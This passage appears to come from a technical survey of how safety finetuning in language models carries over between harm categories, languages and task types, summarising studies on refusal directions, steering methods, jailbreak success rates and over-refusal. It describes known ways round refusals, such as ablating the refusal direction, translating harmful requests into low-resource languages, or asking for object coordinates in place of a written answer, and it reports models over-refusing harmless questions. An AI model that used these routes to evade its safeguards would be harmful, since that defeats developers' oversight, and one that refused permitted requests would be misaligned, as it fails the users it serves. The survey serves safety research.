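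Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a more even spread of harms in the training data makes a model's answers less harmful. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples at random, evenly across harm categories, or evenly but only from examples in which the response refused a harmful request. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 700 prompts from 14 categories, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the average was 2.37.

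| Safety examples added | Random | Even across categories | Even, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Spreading examples evenly across categories did slightly better than random selection at every size, but the confidence intervals overlap in each row. Combining an even spread with choosing only refusals gave a clearer advantage at 150 examples. The small difference between even and random selection isn't strong evidence against the benefit of variety, because a random sample of 150 examples probably covers most of the categories. Pham and colleagues didn't hold out any category, so the experiment can't show how well the model would handle a harm with no examples.

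### Refusal rates by category

If training on some harms covered all the others, refusal rates would be similar across categories. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured these rates for 56 models in *SORRY-Bench*, using ten requests in each of 44 categories. They wrote many of the requests themselves because earlier datasets covered some harms more than others. Across ten such datasets, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as those about fraud.

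Compliance varied greatly between categories. On average, the models complied with only about 9 to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes or sexual crimes. Most models answered requests for legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all of them. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused every request, so other models' failures to refuse in those categories don't mean that the requests are impossible to recognise.

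Many of these differences reflect what developers wanted. GPT-4o refused every request to write sexually explicit content but answered most requests for advice on adult topics, as OpenAI's published rules at the time permitted. This shows that finetuning can separate two closely related categories when the developer wants it to. A low refusal rate may therefore be a policy choice instead of a failure of transfer. Developers rarely publish enough about their data to show whether a high rate comes from transfer or from direct training on that category. Each category also has only ten requests, so one answer changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

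The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may be a poor guide to the gaps in current models. Testing whether training on some harms covers others would require a similar breakdown for models whose safety training data is public.

### When coverage reaches too far

Over-refusal occurs when refusal training transfers to requests that a model should answer. In the linear model, suppose the part specific to assault represents only the topic, so a harmless question about self-defence has the activation (0, 4, 0). Training on assault raises this question's score by 16/25, or 64%, of the gain for assault. When assault reaches a score of 2, self-defence reaches 1.28 and fraud reaches 0.72. Training only on assault therefore makes the model refuse the harmless question while it still answers the fraud request.

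Adding self-defence questions with helpful answers to the training data can solve both problems. If training keeps their score at 0 while raising the assault score to 2, it can't put any weight on the second axis. The weights become (2/3, 0, 0), and the fraud score also reaches 2. Matched harmless examples could therefore improve coverage of other harms as well as reduce over-refusal. This works only if the specific component represents just the topic. For hate speech, that component seems to carry information about harm, so harmless examples on the same topic would remove less of its weight.

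*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation of over-refusal. Harmful training requests contain harmless cues as well as harmful ones, and the model learns to refuse in response to either. The paper's remedy takes these cues into account during safety finetuning.

More safety training can also worsen over-refusal. Pham and colleagues found that models refused more of the safe questions in XSTest as the number of safety examples grew. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3's rate of mistaken refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2%. A refusal rate measured only on harmful requests would not include these mistaken refusals.

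### Training a model to name the harm

If training ties refusal to the wording or topic of its examples, one remedy is to train the model to identify what is harmful before it answers. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called concept concentration. GPT-4o rewrote the refusals in the training data to include reasoning about the request, the names of any harmful concepts and a check of those concepts before declining. For a question about evading the police, the named concepts might be "evading law enforcement" and "illegal activities". The training set combined 10,000 harmful requests with 60,000 ordinary ones.

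The method aims to concentrate information about harm in a linear subspace, where simple edits can remove it. The two theoretical results offered in support are unconvincing. The first is a theorem that no useful edit can completely remove a harmful concept in the general case, because every edit that does so distorts activations more than replacing them all with their average. This can't be true as stated, because if harm lies along one axis and an independent topic along another, setting the harm coordinate to its average removes harm and leaves the topic intact.

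The second result is that, after training on both tasks, the covariance between the activations and the harm label lies along the direction that the model uses to identify harm. But for a yes-or-no label, this covariance is always a single vector, proportional to the difference in means, so the result doesn't rule out further, nonlinear information about harm elsewhere. Yang, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory, which has separate outputs for concepts and replies, differs from the language models they trained.

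The experiments are better evidence that the method is useful. They compared ordinary training data with the rewritten data, using two methods that learn small edits to activations. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT edits activations within a small subspace. The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, along with results for circuit breakers.

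| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, usual data | Llama 3.1 8B, concepts named | Qwen2.5 7B, usual data | Qwen2.5 7B, concepts named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Naming concepts greatly improved LoFiT and ReFT, but circuit breakers trained on their usual data still stopped more jailbreaks than either. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that circuit breakers often produce random or repetitive text, whereas their own models give a readable refusal. LoFiT with a different reasoning format reached 17.1% for Llama and 18.6% for Qwen, so part of the improvement may come from reasoning before the answer, whatever its format.

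However, naming the specific harm does seem to matter. When the researchers replaced parts of the reasoning with fixed, generic text, jailbreaks on Llama succeeded more often, by 3.5 to 36 percentage points depending on the attack. Training with named concepts also reduced over-refusal, though Qwen still refused 21.2% of 250 safe XSTest questions, compared with 32.8% after ordinary training.

The evidence that the representation of harm became more linear is mainly a plot of activations at layer 16 of Llama, in which harmful and helpful prompts are further apart. A two-dimensional plot can't show how much information about harm lies outside the directions it displays. The tests also used new styles of jailbreak but no new categories of harm, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to name assault and theft would recognise a harm that was not named in its training data.

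### Editing concepts while the model writes

Another approach changes the model's activations during the reply instead of its weights. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3. It learns a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns, called concepts, and assigns each token of the reply to the nearest one. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it gives each token only one concept.

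The harmfulness of a concept depends on how often it appears in harmful training replies. If it appears in N replies, of which H are harmful, and r is the overall share of harmful replies, then:

p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

For example, with r = 0.3, a concept that appears in 30 replies, 24 of them harmful, has p = 27/40, or 0.675. The extra terms keep a concept that appears in only one or two replies from getting an extreme p. TRACE treats a concept as harmful if p is above r. When a token has a harmful concept, TRACE rotates the token's activation in the direction from that concept's average to the closest benign concept's average.

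A small recurrent network also processes the activations and concepts in order and assigns each token a risk q. The total risk after t tokens is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_t), so risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a total of 0.64. During generation, this detector had a higher F1 than Kelp, an earlier method, in five of six comparisons. For example, on Llama's replies to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, its F1 was 0.789 and Kelp's was 0.693.

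The next table shows the effects of steering on WildGuard prompts. The attack success rate is measured on prompts that originally got a harmful reply, and the refusal rate on those that originally got a safe one. Many of the safe replies were already refusals. CAST adds a refusal direction only when the prompt meets a learned condition, and Self-Reminder is a prompt that asks the model to respond responsibly.

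| Intervention | Qwen3, attack success | Qwen3, refusals | Llama 3.1, attack success | Llama 3.1, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% | 85.4% | 30.7% |
| Add refusal direction | 0.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| CAST | 27.8% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 42.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.9% | 32.6% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% | 59.2% | 31.3% |

Adding the refusal direction stopped every attack but made the models refuse almost everything. TRACE hardly changed the refusal rate, but the models still gave many harmful replies, and Self-Reminder reduced harmful replies about as much. TRACE did much better on another dataset, S-Eval, where it cut attack success from 63.4% to 6.2% in Qwen3 and from 76.6% to 11.0% in Llama. With Self-Reminder, attack success was 18.2% in Qwen3 and 45.0% in Llama.

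Part of the reduction may come from damage to the text. In harmful Qwen3 replies to WildGuard prompts, TRACE edited about 63% of tokens, compared with about 11% in safe replies. Three of the six model-dataset combinations fell outside one of the researchers' limits for text quality.

The concepts are also only a partial guide to what the model represents. The training objective pushed harmful and safe replies towards different concepts, so some of the separation comes from the method. A language model gave consistent names to 53% of the concepts that were common enough to test. In one common edit, TRACE moved activations from a concept for cyberattack guides towards one for refusing information requests. Records of these edits help a developer see which harms the system acts on, but Garg and colleagues caution that a concept's name doesn't establish why the system made an edit.

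TRACE's coverage depends on its codebook. If the training replies include cyberattacks but not poisoning, TRACE will assign each token about poisoning to the nearest existing concept. If that concept is benign, TRACE won't edit the token. Garg and colleagues trained and tested on prompts from the same dataset each time, so their results don't show how often this would happen with a new kind of harm.

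## Coverage across languages and types of task

A model finetuned to refuse every category of harmful request in English may still answer a violent request when it is written in Swahili or asks the model to locate something in a photograph. In the linear model of training, the more similar the activations of two requests are, the more refusal carries over from one to the other. A translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every token, so how much refusal carries over depends on how similarly the model represents the two versions.

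### Toxic text in other languages

Early evidence suggested that training a model in English to be less toxic also makes it less toxic in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on only English data, the same 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues had used for GPT-2. They then generated 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages and checked whether at least one was toxic. In the multilingual model mGPT, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama 3 8B it fell proportionally less, from 64.2% to 20.1%, possibly because they trained less than 2% of the larger models' parameters.

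The paper attributes the transfer to neurons that work in many languages. Among the 100 neurons in mGPT whose output directions best matched an English toxicity probe, 36 were active while the model wrote toxic text. Some of these promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once. English training made the 36 neurons less active in all the languages. Reducing their activity directly, without training, cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

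The neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reducing the activation of such neurons is only a small part of how DPO works. Much of the transfer may therefore depend on other weights that the languages share.

Bilingual sentence retrieval partly predicted how well the reduction in toxicity transferred to each language. This test takes the activations for a sentence in one language, finds the English sentence with the most similar activations, and counts how often it is the correct translation. In mGPT, retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech showed the smallest reductions, but they also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation could reflect similar representations, more training text, or both.

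These results concern how a model continues a text, not whether it refuses a request. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found that refusals of malicious instructions transferred little between languages. Their toxicity classifier supported only languages with medium or large amounts of training text.

### A refusal direction shared by many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from those that studied probes and personas) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered less than 10% of the harmful requests in English but 57 to 83% of those in Yoruba.

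The single direction that controls refusals in English also controlled them in the other languages, and ablating it greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect and were roughly parallel to the English one. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The researchers conclude that the direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably.

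Each language's refusal direction was computed only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse in that language. The results show that refusals in different languages depend on a shared direction, but they don't show how often a harmful request activates it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. But Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German, compared with 83% of those in Yoruba, where the separation was better. So poor separation, at least by this measure, can't fully explain the failures.

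### Three low-resource languages

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that clearly has little text for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered before and after one language's refusal direction was ablated.

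| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The refusal direction for Belarusian aligns closely with the one for English, and ablating either removes nearly all refusals in both languages. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English requests, and ablating it makes the model refuse more Bashkir requests.

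The model already answered most Bashkir and Tajik requests, so ablation could raise those rates only a little. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise in compliance by the largest possible rise:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ = 0.63). Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

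At layer 30, where the English direction was extracted, the cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, no more than expected by chance. The alignment was strongest at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik.

A harm signal that appears at a different depth than in English may not trigger refusal, because each layer can read only what is in the residual stream when it runs. Suppose layer 32 converts the signal into a refusal. In English, the signal is present by layer 30, so layer 32 can use it. If the signal in Bashkir becomes readable only at layer 37, it is too late for layer 32, and the later layers may be unable to turn it into a refusal. An early signal, as in Tajik, may also fail, because the layers in between can cancel or transform it so that by layer 32 it no longer lies along the direction that layer 32 reads.

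This account is plausible, but the cosines alone don't establish it. The Bashkir direction may also be inaccurate, because few Bashkir prompts would have qualified if Ivanova, like Wang and colleagues, kept only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can still refuse in both languages when the signal is strong enough.

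### Weak signals and missing recognition

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages but don't refuse them. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The drop was much larger in Qwen (from 85.6% to 28.8%) than in Gemma (from 94.5% to 70.3%).

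A harm direction computed from ten high-resource languages still mostly gave harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones in other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But the harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 4. In English, harmful requests score about 6 and harmless ones about 1. In a low-resource language, the scores are 3 and −1. A probe with its threshold at 1 would separate the harmful and harmless requests in the low-resource language, but the model would refuse neither.

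Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed stronger steering. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They added the direction for prompts classified as harmful and ablated it for the rest, which raised the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

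The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast, because a harm score of 3 instead of 6 also means a weaker representation of harm. The AUROC may overstate recognition, since PolyRefuse consists mostly of translated AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, which differ in topic and form as well as harmfulness. The best classifiers did transfer to two other safety datasets, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90 for Gemma but only 0.71 to 0.77 for Llama.

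Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer with different prompts. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using the dataset Do-Not-Answer. If r is the English difference in means and s is the difference in means in the other language, the share of the English signal that remains is:

retained share = (r · s) / (r · r)

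At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was between −8% and 9% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. A negative value means that harmful prompts lie slightly towards the harmless side of the English direction. Native speakers rewrote the prompts to fit local culture, but this barely changed the direction within each language. The cosine between the literal and localised versions was at least 0.95, although part of that similarity comes from subtracting the same harmless average from both.

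Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5 at adjacent layers (15 and 16), so depth probably doesn't explain why their results disagree. The prompts are a more likely explanation. Oppong and colleagues measured activations instead of refusals, so their results don't show how often the models would have answered.

### Minionese

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless version of similar structure and length to limit shortcuts. It tested each pair in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text, and also tested several other changes of wording or script.

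With plain translation, Llama answered about 8% of harmful requests in the highest tier and more than 70% in the lowest two. Across all the kinds of change, refusals dropped most sharply between the second and third tiers. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and wording in the second tier, but in only 31% of those in the third. Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%, and Aya's from 75% to 31%. A gradual weakening of the harm signal could cause such a sudden drop if refusal depends on a threshold.

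The probe results suggest that the reason for failure varies by tier. Harm probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, even where the models often complied. In the fourth and lowest tier, accuracy declined, and the probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in the third tier the harm signal is mostly present but too weak to trigger refusal, while in the fourth the representation of harm itself breaks down.

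The breakdown is less certain than it seems, because these probes were trained on the last token of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group mainly by whether the model refuses. If a model answers nearly every request in Zulu, a probe at that position may find little difference between harmful and harmless requests, even if the model recognised the harm at an earlier token. Probes at the last token of the request would test recognition better.

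The study also compared harm subspaces, each a small set of dimensions that the probes use, by their first principal angle. This is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The angle between the English subspace and those of other languages was 40 to 65° in the highest tier and 85 to 90° in the lowest. Some of this angle may be error, because probe weights fitted to a few hundred prompts are noisy. The angle between two English subspaces fitted to different halves of the prompts would give a baseline.

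### Training aimed at shared neurons

If languages share some safety mechanisms, developers could target those in finetuning. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies neurons that affect refusal in each language and finds which of them also affect refusal in English. It then trains only the English safety neurons, using parallel translations of safety examples, so that the model learns to use these neurons for requests in other languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) trains shared neurons on English safety data alone and reports improvements in languages outside the training data and on requests with images.

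*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) finds that the safety neurons of different languages overlap moderately, and that changing those found in one language can improve safety in others. Methods like this direct training towards shared neurons, so their success doesn't show that ordinary safety finetuning transfers equally well. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that behaviour learned in high-resource languages often degrades in low-resource ones.

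### Answering a question and locating an object

Coverage can also fail across tasks in the same language. Some vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do visual grounding, which means returning the coordinates of a point on an object or a box around it. A robot or a program that operates a computer can act on these coordinates directly.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. The requests in each pair share an image and intent, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a location. The requests cover direct harm, social bias (such as picking out a person by a stereotype) and physical safety around robots. The table gives average refusal rates for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

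| Kind of harm | Refused when asked for words | Refused when asked for a location |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused fewer location requests in every domain. System prompts with instructions to refuse harmful requests didn't eliminate the difference, even when the prompts specified placeholder coordinates to return instead of a location.

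VisionReasoner 7B writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On social bias, its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of location requests, but it then located a target in more than 99% of them. The model clearly failed to turn recognition of harm into refusal. Its reasoning supported refusal in only 12.5% of direct harm requests and 3.0% of physical safety requests, so in those domains it may often have failed to recognise the harm.

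Shayegani and colleagues then finetuned Qwen3-VL 8B and VisionReasoner on 120 to 300 refusals, most of them for location requests, along with several thousand harmless examples. The refusal rate for harmful location requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points, averaged over the three domains. The models' ability to locate ordinary objects hardly changed.

They also varied the training data for Qwen3-VL. The first three columns of results show refusals of harmful location requests, and the last column shows mistaken refusals on MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless questions about images.

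| Training data | Direct harm | Social bias | Physical safety | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Full mixture | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 24.7% |
| Safety examples answered in words only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 27.3% |
| Safety examples asking for locations only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Direct harm only, both tasks | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% | 26.3% |
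| Social bias only, both tasks | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% | 26.3% |

In this model, the type of task limited transfer more than the kind of harm did. Training on refusals in words didn't carry over to location requests, but training on refusals of location requests also increased refusals in words. Transfer between kinds of harm was often large when the training included location requests. For example, training on direct harm alone raised refusals of social bias requests from 15.0% to 73.4%.

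The comparison between tasks isn't quite fair, however, because the words-only mixture had 20 refusals and the locations-only mixture had 100. The locations-only mixture also contained 1,548 examples of locating ordinary objects, none of them refusals. Those examples may have taught the model to return a location whatever the request, which would explain why its refusal rates fell below those of the original model.

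The full mixture also increased mistaken refusals, from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench. VisionReasoner's rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0% or 13.0%, depending on the format of the refusals. Including harmless safety-related examples limited mistaken refusals. Without them, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless location request in the social bias test.

The activations shifted in a similar way. The researchers took the average activations for harmless Alpaca prompts (μ₀) and harmful AdvBench prompts (μ₁) at the last token of the prompt, and placed each request x on a line between them:

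position = ((x − μ₀) · r) / (r · r), where r = μ₁ − μ₀

A position of 0 matches the harmless average, and a position of 1 matches the harmful average. In VisionReasoner, harmful location requests moved from 0.08 to 0.49 after finetuning on plain-text refusals, while harmless ones moved from 0.04 to 0.11. In Qwen3-VL, harmful requests moved from 0.23 to 0.56 and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. The shift was mostly specific to harmful requests, which is consistent with the refusal rates.

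But this line, like other directions computed from such prompts, reflects both harm and refusal. Finetuning could have moved the harmful requests along it by teaching the models to recognise harm in location requests, or by strengthening the link between harm they already recognised and refusal. For social bias, VisionReasoner's written reasoning makes the second explanation more likely.
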